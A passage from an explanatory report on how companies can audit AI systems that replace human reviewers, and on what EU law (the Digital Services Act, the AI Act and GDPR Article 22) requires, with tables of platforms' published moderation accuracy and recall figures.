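All these audits need someone who can recognise an error, and the people best able to do so are often the reviewers the company has just replaced. Outside experts can help, but they cost more and may not know the company's products or unwritten rules.

Before the reviewers leave, a company can have them build a collection of items with agreed answers. At least two people should judge each item separately, so the company also learns how often skilled reviewers disagree. If they disagree on 10% of items, a gap of two percentage points between people and AI may reflect only whose opinion the company treated as correct.

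A collection of test items loses value over time because the company changes its rules, new kinds of errors appear, and the items may end up in the data that developers use to train or adjust the AI. Someone with up-to-date knowledge has to keep adding to it, and a company may have nobody who can do this if its junior staff no longer learn by reviewing.

Using a second AI system as the judge is cheaper, and it may work well for errors that a calculation or a database can confirm. For other kinds of errors, it may miss the same ones as the first system. A company could test the judge by having people label a random part of the sample, including items that both AI systems approved. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the judge or the labelling instructions, because such changes can affect the figures, as Meta found when it changed its reviewers' training and workflow.

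Later events, such as a cancer diagnosis, a failed part or a court ruling, sometimes provide an answer that does not depend on anyone's judgment. These events are the best check on the experts, but many errors, such as a wrong but plausible explanation of a refund, are never followed by one.

### What European law requires

None of the main EU rules makes an organisation compare its AI with the people it replaced. One set of rules makes online platforms publish how much their automated moderation catches. Most of the others require only that a person be available or involved:

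| Duty | In force in December 2026? | Requires a measured detection rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act: publish error rates of automated moderation | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Services Act: qualified staff supervise complaint decisions | Yes | No |
| Digital Services Act: outside bodies can hear disputes | Yes | No |
| Digital Services Act: yearly independent audits of the largest platforms | Yes | No, but auditors can check the published rates |
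| AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems | No, postponed | No |
| AI Act: developers declare how accurate high-risk systems are | No, postponed | Partly |
| GDPR, Article 22: limits on fully automated decisions | Yes | No |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out what platforms must publish under the Digital Services Act, including the accuracy, precision and recall (detection rate) of their automated systems. The largest platforms must also give these figures for each official EU language. The harmonised rules have applied since 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission, and the largest platforms report twice a year.

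Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports, which cover the second half of 2025. These are some of the figures that the platforms gave:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
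| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The table shows why requiring platforms to publish only their systems' accuracy would be nearly useless. Facebook's systems could miss almost half of all violations and their accuracy would still round to 100%, as long as no more than about 1% of posts broke the rules. YouTube's figures imply that its automated systems missed nearly every violation but were still right about almost 99% of items.

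The figures do not show that X moderates far better than YouTube, because each platform chose its own method. YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way, since it reported over 99.9% for advertisements. The figures also cover only automated systems, and people may have caught some of what those systems missed. They are more useful for tracking one platform over time. Facebook's 52% dates from before Meta announced its wider move to AI, so later reports can show whether the rate has changed if Meta keeps the same method.

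Compliance was uneven. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, X gave them for seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country instead. Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public database in which platforms must record individual moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Outsiders therefore can't sample the decisions that AI made alone, as a good audit would need to.

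The regulation also makes it optional for platforms to report the accuracy of their human reviewers, though they must report recall for their automated systems. Requiring the same figures for human reviewers, on the same items, would do more than any other small change to show what platforms gain or lose by switching to automated review.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, which can't be made by automated means alone. Users can complain when a platform removes their posts or leaves up content that they reported as illegal. They can also take a dispute to an outside body under Article 21, although its decisions don't bind the platform. Platforms must publish how many of their decisions each route reversed.

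These reversal rates describe only the decisions that someone contested. A high rate can mean that a platform makes many mistakes, or that users mainly contest the clearest ones. A low rate can mean that few people complain. In Michigan, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the unemployment agency's decisions that reached them in the year to September 2016, but that figure could not show how many wrong fraud accusations were never appealed.

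Article 37 also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether they meet their duties under the act. The auditors could relabel a random sample to test the published detection rates, but the act does not require them to determine whether AI catches as much as human reviewers did.

The AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as many medical devices and systems used in hiring. Most review of code, research papers and ordinary business letters falls outside that category. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias and override them, but it sets no minimum for how many of the AI's errors those people must catch. Article 15, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how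 the developer measured it. That figure may not hold for the items another organisation reviews, and it does not measure how well that organisation's staff perform.

These duties were supposed to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

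Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows them in some cases, for example with the person's explicit consent, but the person can then demand that a human review the decision. European regulators say that the human must have real authority to change the outcome. These rules protect people who know about a decision and object to it, but they don't require anyone to measure how often the human notices a mistake. Involving a human doesn't ensure that mistakes are caught. Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had involved an investigator.
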